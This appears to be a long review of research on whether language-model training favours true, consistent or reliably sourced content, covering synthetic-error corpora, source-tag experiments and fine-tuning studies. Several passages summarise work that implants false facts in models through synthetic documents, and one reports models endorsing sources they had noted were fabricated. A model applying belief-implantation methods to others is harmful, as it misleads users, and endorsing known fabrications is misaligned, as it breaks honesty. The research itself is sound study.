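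Length seems to explain much of the lean toward wrong answers. The false rules tend to drop terms, so the wrong solutions are 0.58 characters shorter on average. In the bracket example, the rule turns 2x + 15 into 2x + 5. For a model that predicts one character at a time, a solution's probability is the product of its characters' probabilities, so each extra character lowers it unless the model is certain of that character. When the two solutions were the same length, the share rose to between 46.7% and 49.3% on the main corpus and to between 49.3% and 49.9% on the second.

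When the proportions changed, the models favoured the more common answer. On a corpus with 40% correct and 60% coherent wrong solutions, the smallest model gave the wrong solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs. At 20% and 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. A model that matched the corpus frequencies exactly would give the wrong solution 60% of the probability in the first case, and would therefore rank it higher in every pair. These figures therefore don't show that the model exaggerated the majority.

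Widespread misconceptions resemble these coherent errors, since many documents repeat the same mistake in the same form. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that pretrained models can reproduce factual errors from their training text and that later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions. Krestnikov's results suggest that pretraining does not tend to correct such an error when it appears more often than the correct answer.

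A model may favour a false rule less if the rule conflicts with other things it learns. When Krestnikov built checks from other areas of mathematics into problems with coherent errors, the share of pairs won by the correct answer rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest model and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the one with 86 million weights. He did not compute the aggregate share for this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the change reflects a real preference. The lower figure for the larger model is also hard to interpret, because pair accuracy and the aggregate share tend to converge as models grow.

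### Two attempts to vary the description length

The contrast between random and coherent errors fits the compression view, but the two conditions differ in many ways. If compression is the cause, the preference for correct answers should grow gradually as the false system takes more bits to describe. Krestnikov looked for this gradual increase in two ways.

In the first experiment, each type of problem had N false rules, and each wrong solution followed one of them, chosen at random. Each rule is short, but describing the corpus also takes log₂ N bits per problem to specify which rule was used. That is one extra bit per problem with two rules and about 3.3 with ten.

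| Number of false rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy (%) | 46.6 | 77.6 | 82.8 | 84.8 | 88.3 |
| Aggregate share of the correct answer (%) | 47.9 | 47.8 | 41.8 | 41.9 | 38.7 |

The most striking result in the early versions was the jump in pair accuracy from one false rule to two. They attributed it to a restored preference for truth, because a second false rule makes the errors much harder to compress. Mass splitting explains the jump without any such preference. With two equally common false rules, each wrong answer has half the probability it had before, so the correct answer is more probable than either. The aggregate share did not rise. However, these models had only 3.5 million weights, and their poor performance on the mathematics could have hidden a small effect.

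The other experiment, which Krestnikov calls a description-length ladder, is more informative because it included models with 86 million weights, whose share is almost free of this bias. It has four levels, labelled 1, 4, 16 and 64, and the false system takes longer to describe at each successive level. In the larger models, the correct answer's aggregate share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. Measured only against the particular wrong answer in the corpus, the share would have risen from 55.6% to 71.8% because of mass splitting, although the rise again looks like an effect of description length.

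The first level is an exception to the results for coherent errors. It has a single false rule, yet the correct answer's share was above 50% at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest models to 55.6% in the largest. Perhaps this rule was harder to learn than the correct one, which would also explain why the lead shrank in larger models, but the experiment does not test this. The exception shows that models can favour the correct answer even when a false rule is consistent and equally common. It also counts against the idea that they do so only when errors are unpredictable, since the correct answer did better against the predictable errors at the first level than against the unpredictable ones at the other levels.

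Ordinary file compression had also seemed to support a gradual effect. In the early versions, pair accuracy tended to be higher in conditions where gzip compressed the wrong solutions less well than the correct ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.67 over nine conditions. But four of the nine had several false rules. Adding rules makes the text more varied and therefore less compressible, and it also splits the probability, which raises pair accuracy. When Krestnikov compared the aggregate share with compressibility in the five conditions with one to ten false rules, the correlation became negative, though five points are too few to establish a reversal.

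The revised version drops three claims made in the early versions: that a second false rule restores the preference for truth, that the preference grows with the difference in compressibility, and that it persists when correct solutions are outnumbered nine to one. The last claim relied on a pair accuracy that the revised version puts at 59.9%. With 12 equally likely errors, a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct answer 10% and each error 7.5%, so the correct answer would still be more probable than any single error. Many problems in that corpus had fewer than 12 possible errors, so this splitting may not explain the whole figure, but without the errors' combined share, the figure is not evidence that the preference persists.

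### Wikipedia and generated answers

To see whether the contrast extends beyond mathematics, Krestnikov altered names, dates and numbers in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. The random version replaced each one with a random item of the same type. The coherent version replaced each item the same way throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Krestnikov trained the models on equal amounts of original and altered text.

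The original paragraph won about 70% of pairs against random replacements and between 46% and 49% against coherent ones. The result for coherent replacements is informative because each paragraph has only one such version, and it agrees with the results in mathematics. The result for random replacements is uninformative because a paragraph has so many possible random versions that each gets almost no probability, so a model that only matched frequencies would choose the original nearly every time.

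An attempt to compute the aggregate share failed. It used paragraphs with a single replaceable item and a list of possible replacements, giving an average of 2,764 false versions per paragraph. Models trained on random replacements gave the original between 1.6% and 4.0% of the probability. Models trained on unaltered Wikipedia text should have given it close to 100%, but gave it only 1.7% to 5.6%. The small probabilities of the thousands of false versions added up to far more than the probability of the original, so the test cannot show whether models have a preference. The Wikipedia experiment therefore confirms only that models do not favour the truth over coherent falsehoods.

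The kind of error in the training data also affected the models' own answers. When each model answered 500 problems by always choosing the most probable next character, those trained with random errors did better at every model size.

| Correct solutions (%) | 3.5M weights | 12M | 26M | 86M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with random errors | 30.5 | 46.7 | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Trained with coherent errors | 20.8 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 35.6 |

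The practical difference is real, but it can arise without a preference for correct answers, because people make mistakes in different ways. Choosing the most probable continuation favours the correct answer when errors are spread across many forms, but it is close to a coin toss when there is only one false answer and it is equally common. The gap varied by type of problem. Among the models with 86 million weights, it was widest for factoring (70.4% against 38.3%), while those trained with random errors never got a multi-step arithmetic problem right.

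### When a model can learn which error to expect

When the experiments on description length used more than one kind of error, the model could not predict which one would appear. Krestnikov later varied whether the model could predict the error from the problem. The corpora contained 500,000 texts, and the models trained on fewer than half of them and answered about 2,500 new problems. The null value was again 50%, or at most 51.3% after a small correction.

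The first test was whether larger models favoured correct answers over random errors under these conditions. Among problems whose possible answers have the same length, the correct answer's share rose from 15.1% in the smallest GPT-2 model to 48.5% in one with 202 million weights. Two Qwen3 models, with 418 million and 474 million weights, reached 56.8% and 54.9%. A GPT-2 model with 413 million weights averaged 51.2% over two runs, one of which was at the null value. Architecture therefore seems to matter as well as size. The choice of problems also seems to matter, since the 474-million-weight model's share was only 49.6% when problems with answers of different lengths were included. With coherent errors, the share stayed between 49.4% and 52.4% throughout.

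In the learnable condition, each false answer is the correct product plus one of ten numbers in a fixed table. A digit calculated from the problem determines which number is added. For example, if that digit is the last digit of the first factor and the table entry for 3 is 7, the false answer to 23 × 14 is 322 + 7 = 329. The corpus contains many different errors, as in the random condition, but a model that has learned the table and the rule for choosing an entry can predict each of them.

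The correct answer's share was about 55% when the choice of error was unpredictable and about 43% when it was learnable. Krestnikov scored both conditions against the same list of about 17 or 18 possible errors per problem, so the splitting of probability among many errors cannot explain the difference. The drop also appeared in models with more than a billion weights.

He then made the selecting rule harder by letting it depend on two or three digits, while keeping the table of ten entries. To see how far a model had learned the rule, he compared the correct answer with only the false answer that the rule selects. A frequency matcher that knows the rule gives each of them 1/2, so the correct answer's share of the two is 50%. One that knows only the table gives each entry 1/20, and the share becomes

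(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/20) = 10/11, or about 91%

In the model with 474 million weights, this figure was 65.1% with one digit, 88.6% with two and 91.6% with three. The model had partly learned the simplest rule and almost nothing of the hardest. Meanwhile, the aggregate share against all possible errors rose from below 50% back to about 50%.

This is the best evidence in the paper that predictability matters, because the table of errors stays the same and only the rule for selecting from it changes. But the share returned only to about 50%, below the 55% seen with random errors. Part of the 12-point difference between the random and learnable conditions must therefore have another cause, such as the wider range of errors in the random condition.

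In another condition, a hash function, which scrambles its input into a practically unpredictable number, selected a single false answer for each problem. This resembles the cryptographic example in which a short program produces errors that look random to the learner. The problem fully determined the false answer, but the models could not compute it for new problems. Their aggregate shares were almost the same as with random errors (49.1% and 49.6% in the 474-million-weight model, with answers of all lengths included). Having a short description gave the error system no advantage when the model could not find the pattern, as one would expect from the work on epiplexity.

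### What a share below 50% means

In the learnable condition, the correct answer was still more likely than the false answer that the rule selected, so the 43% does not show a preference for the false system. Together, the two measures suggest that the model gave roughly 43% of the probability on the listed answers to the correct answer, 23% to the error that the rule selected and a third to the other errors. (The calculation is approximate because both figures are averages over problems.) A model that had adopted the false system would have put much more of the probability on the selected error.

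Alternatively, models trained on learnable errors may have been less confident in the correct answer. Having to learn the selecting rule as well may have made them worse at multiplication. The random and learnable corpora came from the same generator but contained different problems, so Krestnikov could not assume that the models were equally competent. He leaves open whether the low share reflects a preference or a lack of confidence. Training models on the same problems in both conditions and testing their multiplication separately would help to settle this.

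In this experiment, making errors predictable lowered the correct answer's share, but it is much less clear that compression is the reason. A model that learns a false system predicts the documents with incorrect answers better, and so has lower loss on them, whether or not anything in training rewards short descriptions. The argument from bits also implied that description length would have a gradual effect, which neither experiment found.

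There appears to be no independent replication or published reply yet. The closest outside work is *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), which studies a one-layer transformer trained on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model learned to separate the two kinds internally because the distinction helped it predict what came next. That result concerns agreement between statements that appear together, whereas the solutions in Krestnikov's corpora contain no sign of whether their source is reliable.

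## How agreement between documents teaches a model which sources to learn from

Unlike Krestnikov's corpora, ordinary text contains many clues to a document's reliability, such as a web address, a house style or the number of spelling mistakes. If documents with a certain feature usually agree with the rest of the training text, learning from them helps a model predict other documents. The model may then learn more from any new document with that feature.

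This is a second way training could favour consistent content. In the bracket problems, the correct answers support each other because they share a rule. Here, a model can favour a statement even if nothing else in the training text supports it. Suppose that a newspaper gives an obscure poet's birthplace as Turin, a gossip site gives Genoa, and no other document mentions the poet. Frequency alone would make the two cities equally likely. But the model could favour Turin if it has learned that the newspaper usually agrees with other documents and that the gossip site often does not.

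### Formal style and correct spelling

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, looked for such preferences in pretrained models. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two contradictory sets of details: birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Five biographies in one style gave the first set, and five in another style gave the second. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on all of them. (Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset.)

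The preference score is pair accuracy, the percentage of test statements for which the model gives the first style's version the higher probability. Each detail has two equally common versions, so a model with no preference should score about 50%.

| First style against second | Preference for the first (%) |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9 |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8 |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7 |
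| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5 |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1 |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3 |
| Social media against novel | 50.2 |

The model favoured formal styles over informal ones but had no preference within either group. Even when the test statements sounded like a novel, the newspaper version won 64.8% of comparisons with the novel version, so a match in wording does not explain the result. Two Chinese models showed similar preferences in Chinese, and in the Pythia models the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. However, the effect was uneven, with newspapers beating novels in 80.1% of comparisons on birth dates but only 55.0% on employers. The score counts wins, so it does not measure how much probability moved.

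These results alone do not show that the model had learned which styles are reliable. LLaMA-2-7B learned newspaper-style and scientific biographies faster even when nothing contradicted them, perhaps because those styles state facts more plainly. For example, one of the novel-style biographies begins with "Once upon a time" and says that the city of Paris gave birth to its subject.

### Teaching a preference for an invented newspaper

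To rule out such differences, Li and colleagues used features that meant nothing to the model beforehand. Each biography now began by citing an invented newspaper from one of two groups, A and B, which contradicted each other about everyone. Some of the people, the evidence set, also had biographies with no named source, m agreeing with group A and n with group B. The rest, the test set, had only two biographies, one from each group.

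With m = 9 and n = 1, ten documents about each person in the evidence set support A's version and two support B's. Each person in the test set has one document supporting each version, so a model that only matched the frequencies for that person would favour neither.

The preference score on the test set was close to 50% when m and n were equal, and rose as the balance shifted towards A. At a ratio of 9 to 1, it kept rising until about the tenth pass through the data, so the model needed a lot of training to pick up the connection. The method also worked when every biography cited the same invented periodical and only the volume number differed, below 1,000 for A and above 1,000 for B.

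The same technique could remove a preference the model already had. The model's preference for newspaper-style over novel-style biographies disappeared when both had equal support. It reversed when nine documents supported the novel's version for every one that supported the newspaper's.

These experiments are good evidence that agreement with other documents can make a model prefer a source, and that this preference extends to the source's new statements. In a sense this is still an effect of frequency, but it depends on how often the source's other claims appear. Every biography is invented, so truth cannot explain the preference. The experiments also involved only fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the original preference for formal text arose this way during pretraining.

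### Learning which definitions to use

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) separated learning about a source from learning from it. They replaced most of the names in facts about 4,000 famous people with random strings, called aliases. Some documents were definitions, which linked an alias such as "xyz" to a name such as Cleopatra. Others paired a question, such as what xyz did, with its answer (queen).

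Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers. Those with the unreliable tag never did, so a definition might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers about abc described somebody else. Training then had two stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions of both kinds, together with the questions and answers.
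2. They continued with definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and no questions.

Afterwards, they asked the model about the new aliases. The correct answers now matched the definitions for both tags, but the model did better on aliases it had seen with the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. The loss on the definitions was almost the same for both tags, so the model could predict both kinds about equally well but made more use of the reliably tagged ones when it answered questions.

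Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. It is meta-learning because the first stage changes how the model learns in the second, and implicit because it results from ordinary training rather than from an algorithm designed to produce it. The second stage has no questions to answer, so nothing in it rewards the model for learning more from some sources than from others.

The effect depends on how well the tag predicts reliability. When each tag was right half of the time, the model ignored the tags. As the tags became more informative, the model relied increasingly on definitions with the reliable tag over those with the unreliable one. When the tags were right 95% of the time, they influenced the model more than the evidence about the individual alias did. The model used false definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though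 the training answers contradicted the false ones. A model could therefore learn occasional errors from a source that is usually right.

The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with size. Larger models also store more information about famous people, which the task requires, so size itself may not be the cause. A small transformer trained from scratch on an artificial number task showed a weak version of the effect, as did an image network, so pretraining is not essential.

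The model did better at giving the name behind an alias when the definition had a new tag than when it had the reliable tag, which does not fit the simple account. The researchers cannot explain this, though the model did better with the reliable tag when they merged the two stages into one.

### How a tag could change learning

One proposed mechanism concerns the directions of the gradients. A training step on a definition changes the weights, and this also changes the model's answers to questions about the alias. How far the step helps with a question depends on the angle between the two gradients, which cosine similarity measures:

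similarity = (g_def · g_question) / (|g_def| |g_question|)

Here g_def is the gradient for the definition and g_question is the gradient for the question with its correct answer. At a value near 1, a small step that lowers the loss on the definition also lowers the loss on the answer, while at 0 the step has almost no effect on the answer. During the first stage, the model may reach weights at which the two gradients agree for definitions with the reliable tag. Training on a new definition with that tag then improves the model's answers to the related questions, even though it never trains on those answers.

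Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the similarity for definitions the model had not yet trained on, and it was indeed higher for the reliable tag. They suspect that SGD contributes, because earlier theory suggests that training in small batches favours weights at which the gradients of different batches agree. The tag effect weakened with larger batches and almost vanished when each step used nearly the whole dataset. But performance on everything else fell too, so the test is inconclusive.

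The other proposed mechanism is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions slightly differently depending on their tag and learn to use only one kind when answering. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. While the model was answering a question about an alias, the probe could not predict which tag the alias's definition had carried. The model therefore probably does not look up the tag when it answers, although it could still retrieve only one kind of definition without representing the tag.

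*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the effect as inference to the best explanation, in which the model sees answers that a source's statements would imply and infers that the source is reliable. This is a useful description of the behaviour, but it doesn't explain how gradient descent produces it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues make a similar point about their own suggestion that the tags come to mean "is" and "is not". A model could learn those meanings without changing how it learns from later definitions.

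### True statements near other true statements

A document's claims can also indicate how reliable it is, even without a tag or a distinctive style. If it begins with the claim that the moon landing was a hoax, its next claim may well be false too. Ravfogel and colleagues use the term "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" for the idea that true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones.

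To test it, they used a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled about 71,000 mentions of events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% were false. If these were scattered at random, the probability that two mentions from the same article were both false would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. The measured probability was 0.0009, about twice that. But the labels record whether an event happened, not whether the article is accurate, so a correct report that a meeting did not take place contains a "false" event. The result shows that mentions of events that did not happen cluster together, which is only indirect evidence about false claims.

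The theoretical argument is stronger. In Ravfogel's artificial data, a document consists of two statements, x y and x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, as in "capital of France" and "Paris". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random choices from a list of N attributes. Consider a model that knows all the facts but ignores whether the first statement was true. When it predicts y′, its best probabilities are

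p = ρ + (1 − ρ)/N for the correct attribute

q = (1 − ρ)/N for each of the others

and its average loss is

−p log₂ p − (N − 1) q log₂ q

A model that knows which kind of document it is reading has no loss on the true ones and a loss of log₂ N on the random ones, so its average loss is (1 − ρ) log₂ N. As N grows, the difference between the two losses approaches

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

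The most a model can save by keeping track of truth is the binary entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify whether a document is true or false. With 512 attributes and ρ = 0.5, the loss is about 5.49 bits without keeping track of truth and 4.50 bits with it. The saving is 0.99 bits per document, close to the limit of 1. If 99% of documents are true, the limit is only 0.08 bits.

To get this saving, the model has to compare the first statement with what it already knows, so it must learn the facts first. The experiments showed this order. With ρ = 0.99, a one-layer transformer memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, and it then predicted them with near certainty even after a false first statement. Its internal activity clearly separated true first statements from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. Its confidence in the correct attribute after a false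 first statement fell at about the same time. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same two phases.

Earlier falsehoods also affected a pretrained model, Llama-3-8B. It gave the correct ending of a sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false statements than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues then shifted the model's internal activity in the direction that separates false statements from true ones. This tended to make the correct ending more likely, even after false statements.

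None of this separates truth from consistency, because the false attributes in the artificial data are random. The true statements are the only ones with a pattern, and "truth" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. Suppose instead that each subject had one fixed false attribute, so that the false documents followed a coherent system. A model that did not use the first statement would give the true attribute a probability of ρ and the false one 1 − ρ, at a loss of H₂(ρ). A model that identified the system from the first statement would have no loss. The saving is again H₂(ρ), so training would reward tracking which system a document follows just as much, and would give no incentive to prefer the true one.

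### Groups of sources that agree

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) did use false answers with a pattern. They proposed that a model groups the writers of its training text by common features into clusters called personas. If truthful writers resemble each other in style or in what they assert, a model can recognise the truthful persona and predict what such a writer would say about an unfamiliar subject.

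The researchers tested this with equations from artificial "agents". Each operator had two meanings, and the researchers randomly designated one as true. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true meaning (addition) and 1 under the false one (subtraction). Every equation began with its agent's name. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time and untruthful ones at most 20%.

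In one version of the data, two agents were truthful about all four operators and a third about none. The small transformer was also given new agents' answers on only three of the operators and had to predict their answers on the fourth. It favoured the true answer for agents that had been truthful on the other three, and the false answer for those that had been untruthful. In the other version, each of the first three agents was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The model had no group of generally truthful agents to learn from, and its predictions followed no clear pattern. It predicted false answers from the most truthful new agent, because the original agent most similar to that one gave false answers on the fourth operator.

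The important feature of this data is that some agents agree with each other across subjects. The choice of which meaning counted as true was arbitrary, so swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave the same kind of data. The model learned to imitate either group. Whichever kind of agent it was imitating, linear probes could recover both the true and the false answer from its internal activity, which suggests that it computed both and then selected one. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether true answers are also simpler in real text.

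Alpaca, an early open chat model, also showed signs of personas when tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Fine-tuning it on truthful answers to some of the questions raised its truthfulness on the rest from 39.0% to 74.4% as rated by an automatic judge, and from 31.7% to 58.0% as rated by people. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia gave no such improvement. The questions are mostly unrelated, so the model had not simply learned the missing facts. But "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and the model may have just learned to say "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, its truthfulness as rated by people rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, within the margin of error.

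### Evidence from larger training runs

It is less clear how much of this happens in ordinary pretraining. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) argues instead that pretraining does not distinguish between kinds of content and usually does not take sources into account. This is true of the loss, which treats every document alike. But the models in the experiments with tags and invented newspapers were trained with the same kind of loss and still learned to treat sources differently. The stronger objection is that web text seldom has such clear labels.

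Labels that researchers add have a clear effect. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on a mixture of useful facts and junk. In one case, the junk cut how much useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of 20. When a special token was put in front of every useful passage, the reduction was only a factor of 2, although the models were given no explanation of the token. However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that "useful" here refers to how often the subject recurs, not to whether documents agree.

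Web addresses can serve as labels for real text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with the address at the start of each document needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without addresses. Educational quality scores and topic labels did not noticeably speed up training. One possible reason is that an address identifies a particular source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) also describes full addresses as more informative than quality scores. However, in experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, though not from a longer one.

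None of these studies compares sources that contradict each other on the same facts. No pretraining experiment appears to have done this at scale yet, so the evidence linking agreement to source preferences comes from fine-tuning and small artificial tasks.

*Believe It or Not* (2025), a fine-tuning study with more realistic documents, found that credibility had little effect. The researchers implanted false facts in language models by training them on tens of thousands of synthetic documents. Citing well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all made no difference to how firmly the models adopted a false fact. Making the documents more consistent with the invented background and stating the false fact more directly strengthened adoption considerably. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened adoption somewhat, but also made the documents more generic.

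This is evidence against a strong built-in preference for prestigious sources. It does not contradict the work on tags, because all the documents in each version of the dataset had the same level of credibility and none took the opposing side. The models were therefore never trained on conflicting claims from a respected source and a doubtful one.

A model may also learn the features of text that sounds true. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved copies of OLMo3, a family of open models, from different points in pretraining. The prompts contained obvious truths and falsehoods, each labelled as such. The test claims were common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Even late in training, the models repeatedly switched between classifying claims by whether they were true and by whether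 they sounded true, so performance did not improve steadily.

Similar swings occurred in the other tests. On one arithmetic task, the 32-billion-weight model fell from 81% accuracy to 0% and recovered to 81.7% within 40 billion tokens. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial methods compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which the model uses. If so, a preference for reliable sources could also vary during training, but they did not test this.

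### Source preferences within a prompt

Models also weigh sources when the conflicting statements are in the prompt. This differs from the processes above because the model's weights do not change. The prompt can only bring out preferences the model already has.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. They first measured the probability of each answer with no sources named, then attributed the tables to invented sources. The preference for the source of answer A is the change in its probability:

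preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

If naming the sources raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.65, the preference is 15 percentage points. Averaged over thousands of conflicts, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. The order resembles the preference for formal text that Li and colleagues found. But these models had also been trained to follow instructions, so the ranking may not come from pretraining.

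Repetition could reverse it. The researchers set a government agency against social media accounts in three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average shift towards it (points) | Version favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables from two accounts | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table that names two accounts | 6.2 | Government |
| The same table twice, from one account | 30.0 | Social media |

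Adding a second account made little difference when the table appeared only once, but a second copy from the same account made a large difference. This suggests the models responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources that agreed. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning a small model to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and combining this with a prompt about credibility. When a government source was compared with repeated, unsourced text, the combination reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the original preference.

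Models can also rely on a source even when they are able to detect its faults. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models in more than a million trials and found that they accepted fabricated statistics when combining several sources, although they reliably spotted the same fabrications in isolation. Some endorsed a source even after noting in their reasoning that its figures were fabricated. By contrast, *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes work in which models adjusted how much they relied on other participants according to those participants' record in earlier exchanges.

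## How existing knowledge changes what a model absorbs next

Krestnikov trained most of his models from scratch, so a document could fit only the patterns in its own corpus. A model late in pretraining or in fine-tuning already has much knowledge stored in its weights, and new text can also agree or disagree with that knowledge. If training is compression, a statement that follows from known patterns should need far fewer additional bits than one that contradicts them.

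### The cost of a statement, given a model

Kolmogorov complexity has a conditional form that captures this. For a text x and a model with weights θ,

K(x | θ) = min { |p| : U(p, θ) = x }

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x given a model is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the program can also use the model. Morris and colleagues use this definition in their work on memorisation and estimate it with the text's code length under the model, −log₂ p_θ(x).

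One of their examples is the number 2^100, which has 31 digits. Suppose one model cannot do arithmetic and gives every digit a probability of 1/10. Another can calculate powers, and at each position it gives the right digit a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine. The table shows the loss each model would have on three continuations of "2^100 =", assuming that a wrong digit does not affect later predictions.

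| Continuation | Without arithmetic | With arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| The correct digits | 103 bits | 0.4 bits |
| The correct digits with one changed | 103 bits | 10 bits |
| 31 random digits | 103 bits | about 274 bits |

Random digits take more bits to encode with the second model than with the first because the second assigns high probability to something else. Their conditional complexity cannot be much above 103 bits, since a program can list the digits without using the model. The code length is therefore only an upper bound on K(x | θ), and the bound can be loose for text that contradicts the model.

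A statement that contradicts what a model has already learned requires a bigger change to the model's predictions, but the model does not necessarily learn it more slowly, because the gradient of the loss is larger for a surprising token than for an expected one. Only experiments can show which effect matters more.

### Plausible and implausible falsehoods

*Believe It or Not*, which found that credible sources made no difference to whether a model adopted a false fact, also compared facts of different plausibility. The researchers implanted 24 false facts of four kinds.

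| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact, the researchers usually fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then tested whether the model applied the fact in related tasks, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represents true statements.

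The more plausible facts generally passed these tests. A model trained on documents that gave 450°F instead of 350°F as the usual temperature for baking cakes still preferred 450°F after reasoning about both. Models adopted egregious facts less firmly. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Egregious facts also needed more varied training data. When the researchers cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 without shortening training, adoption of one egregious fact fell from 80% to 50%, while adoption of the more plausible facts did not fall.

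In the result closest to the compression argument, the model's probabilities before training predicted how far it would later adopt each fact, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. The researchers gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answers. Asking the model to rate each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted adoption less well.

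The original model already tended to accept the false versions of recent events, so those facts could score well after training even if training changed little. This may explain part of the relation. Frequency is another possible explanation. Pretraining text must state the inverse square law far more often than it mentions one golfer's career decisions, so training on a false law of gravity has to override more repetitions of the true one. To test the frequency explanation, an experimenter could implant errors that break a well-learned rule but contradict no frequently repeated statement, such as wrong products of large numbers.

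The same study also found that a wider range of training documents made models much better at applying a fact to related questions, though it had little effect on direct ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* likewise found a benefit from varied restatements. So although a plausible fact takes few bits to encode, it may be less useful to the model if the documents containing it are repetitive.

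### Facts the model did not know

In an earlier paper, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2-S on thousands of factual questions, using ten prompts for each. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had fitted most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had fitted everything but lost some of its earlier knowledge. A version trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on held-out questions at its best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. A version trained only on well-known facts scored 40.5% and 40.0%.

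Code length predicts slower learning of unknown facts, because their answers start with a lower probability and so take more bits to encode. But the unknown facts in this experiment were true, and many probably contradicted nothing in the model. The experiment compared facts the model had already stored with facts it had not, so it doesn't show whether a model learns new facts faster when they fit what it already knows. It also used only one model.

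Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on invented biographies of new people was ineffective. They explain that once a model has learned about individuals, it makes overconfident predictions about people it has never encountered, and training on these new people quickly damages the stored associations about the old ones. This explanation does not involve plausibility, since no detail in the biographies follows from any other and a new person's details are therefore no less plausible than those of the people already learned.

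Overconfidence alone can increase the number of bits a model needs to encode a new fact. If there are 200 possible birthplaces, a model that spreads its probability evenly needs 7.6 bits for the right one. A model that gives a wrong town a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly among the others needs about 11 bits. Existing knowledge increases the number of bits here, although nothing the model has learned about that person contradicts the fact.

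Surprising text can also affect a model more widely than expected text. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, inserted 1,320 short texts into training, one at a time. Each ended with one of 12 keywords. One text claimed that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion, and after training on it, a model suggested that polluted water could be vermilion too. The researchers measured this spillover as

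average of [ P(keyword) after training / P(keyword) before training ]

over unrelated prompts on the same theme. The less probable the keyword was in its text before training, the more it spilled over, especially below a probability of about one in a thousand. This held when they compared different texts with the same keyword, so the rarity of the word itself does not explain it.

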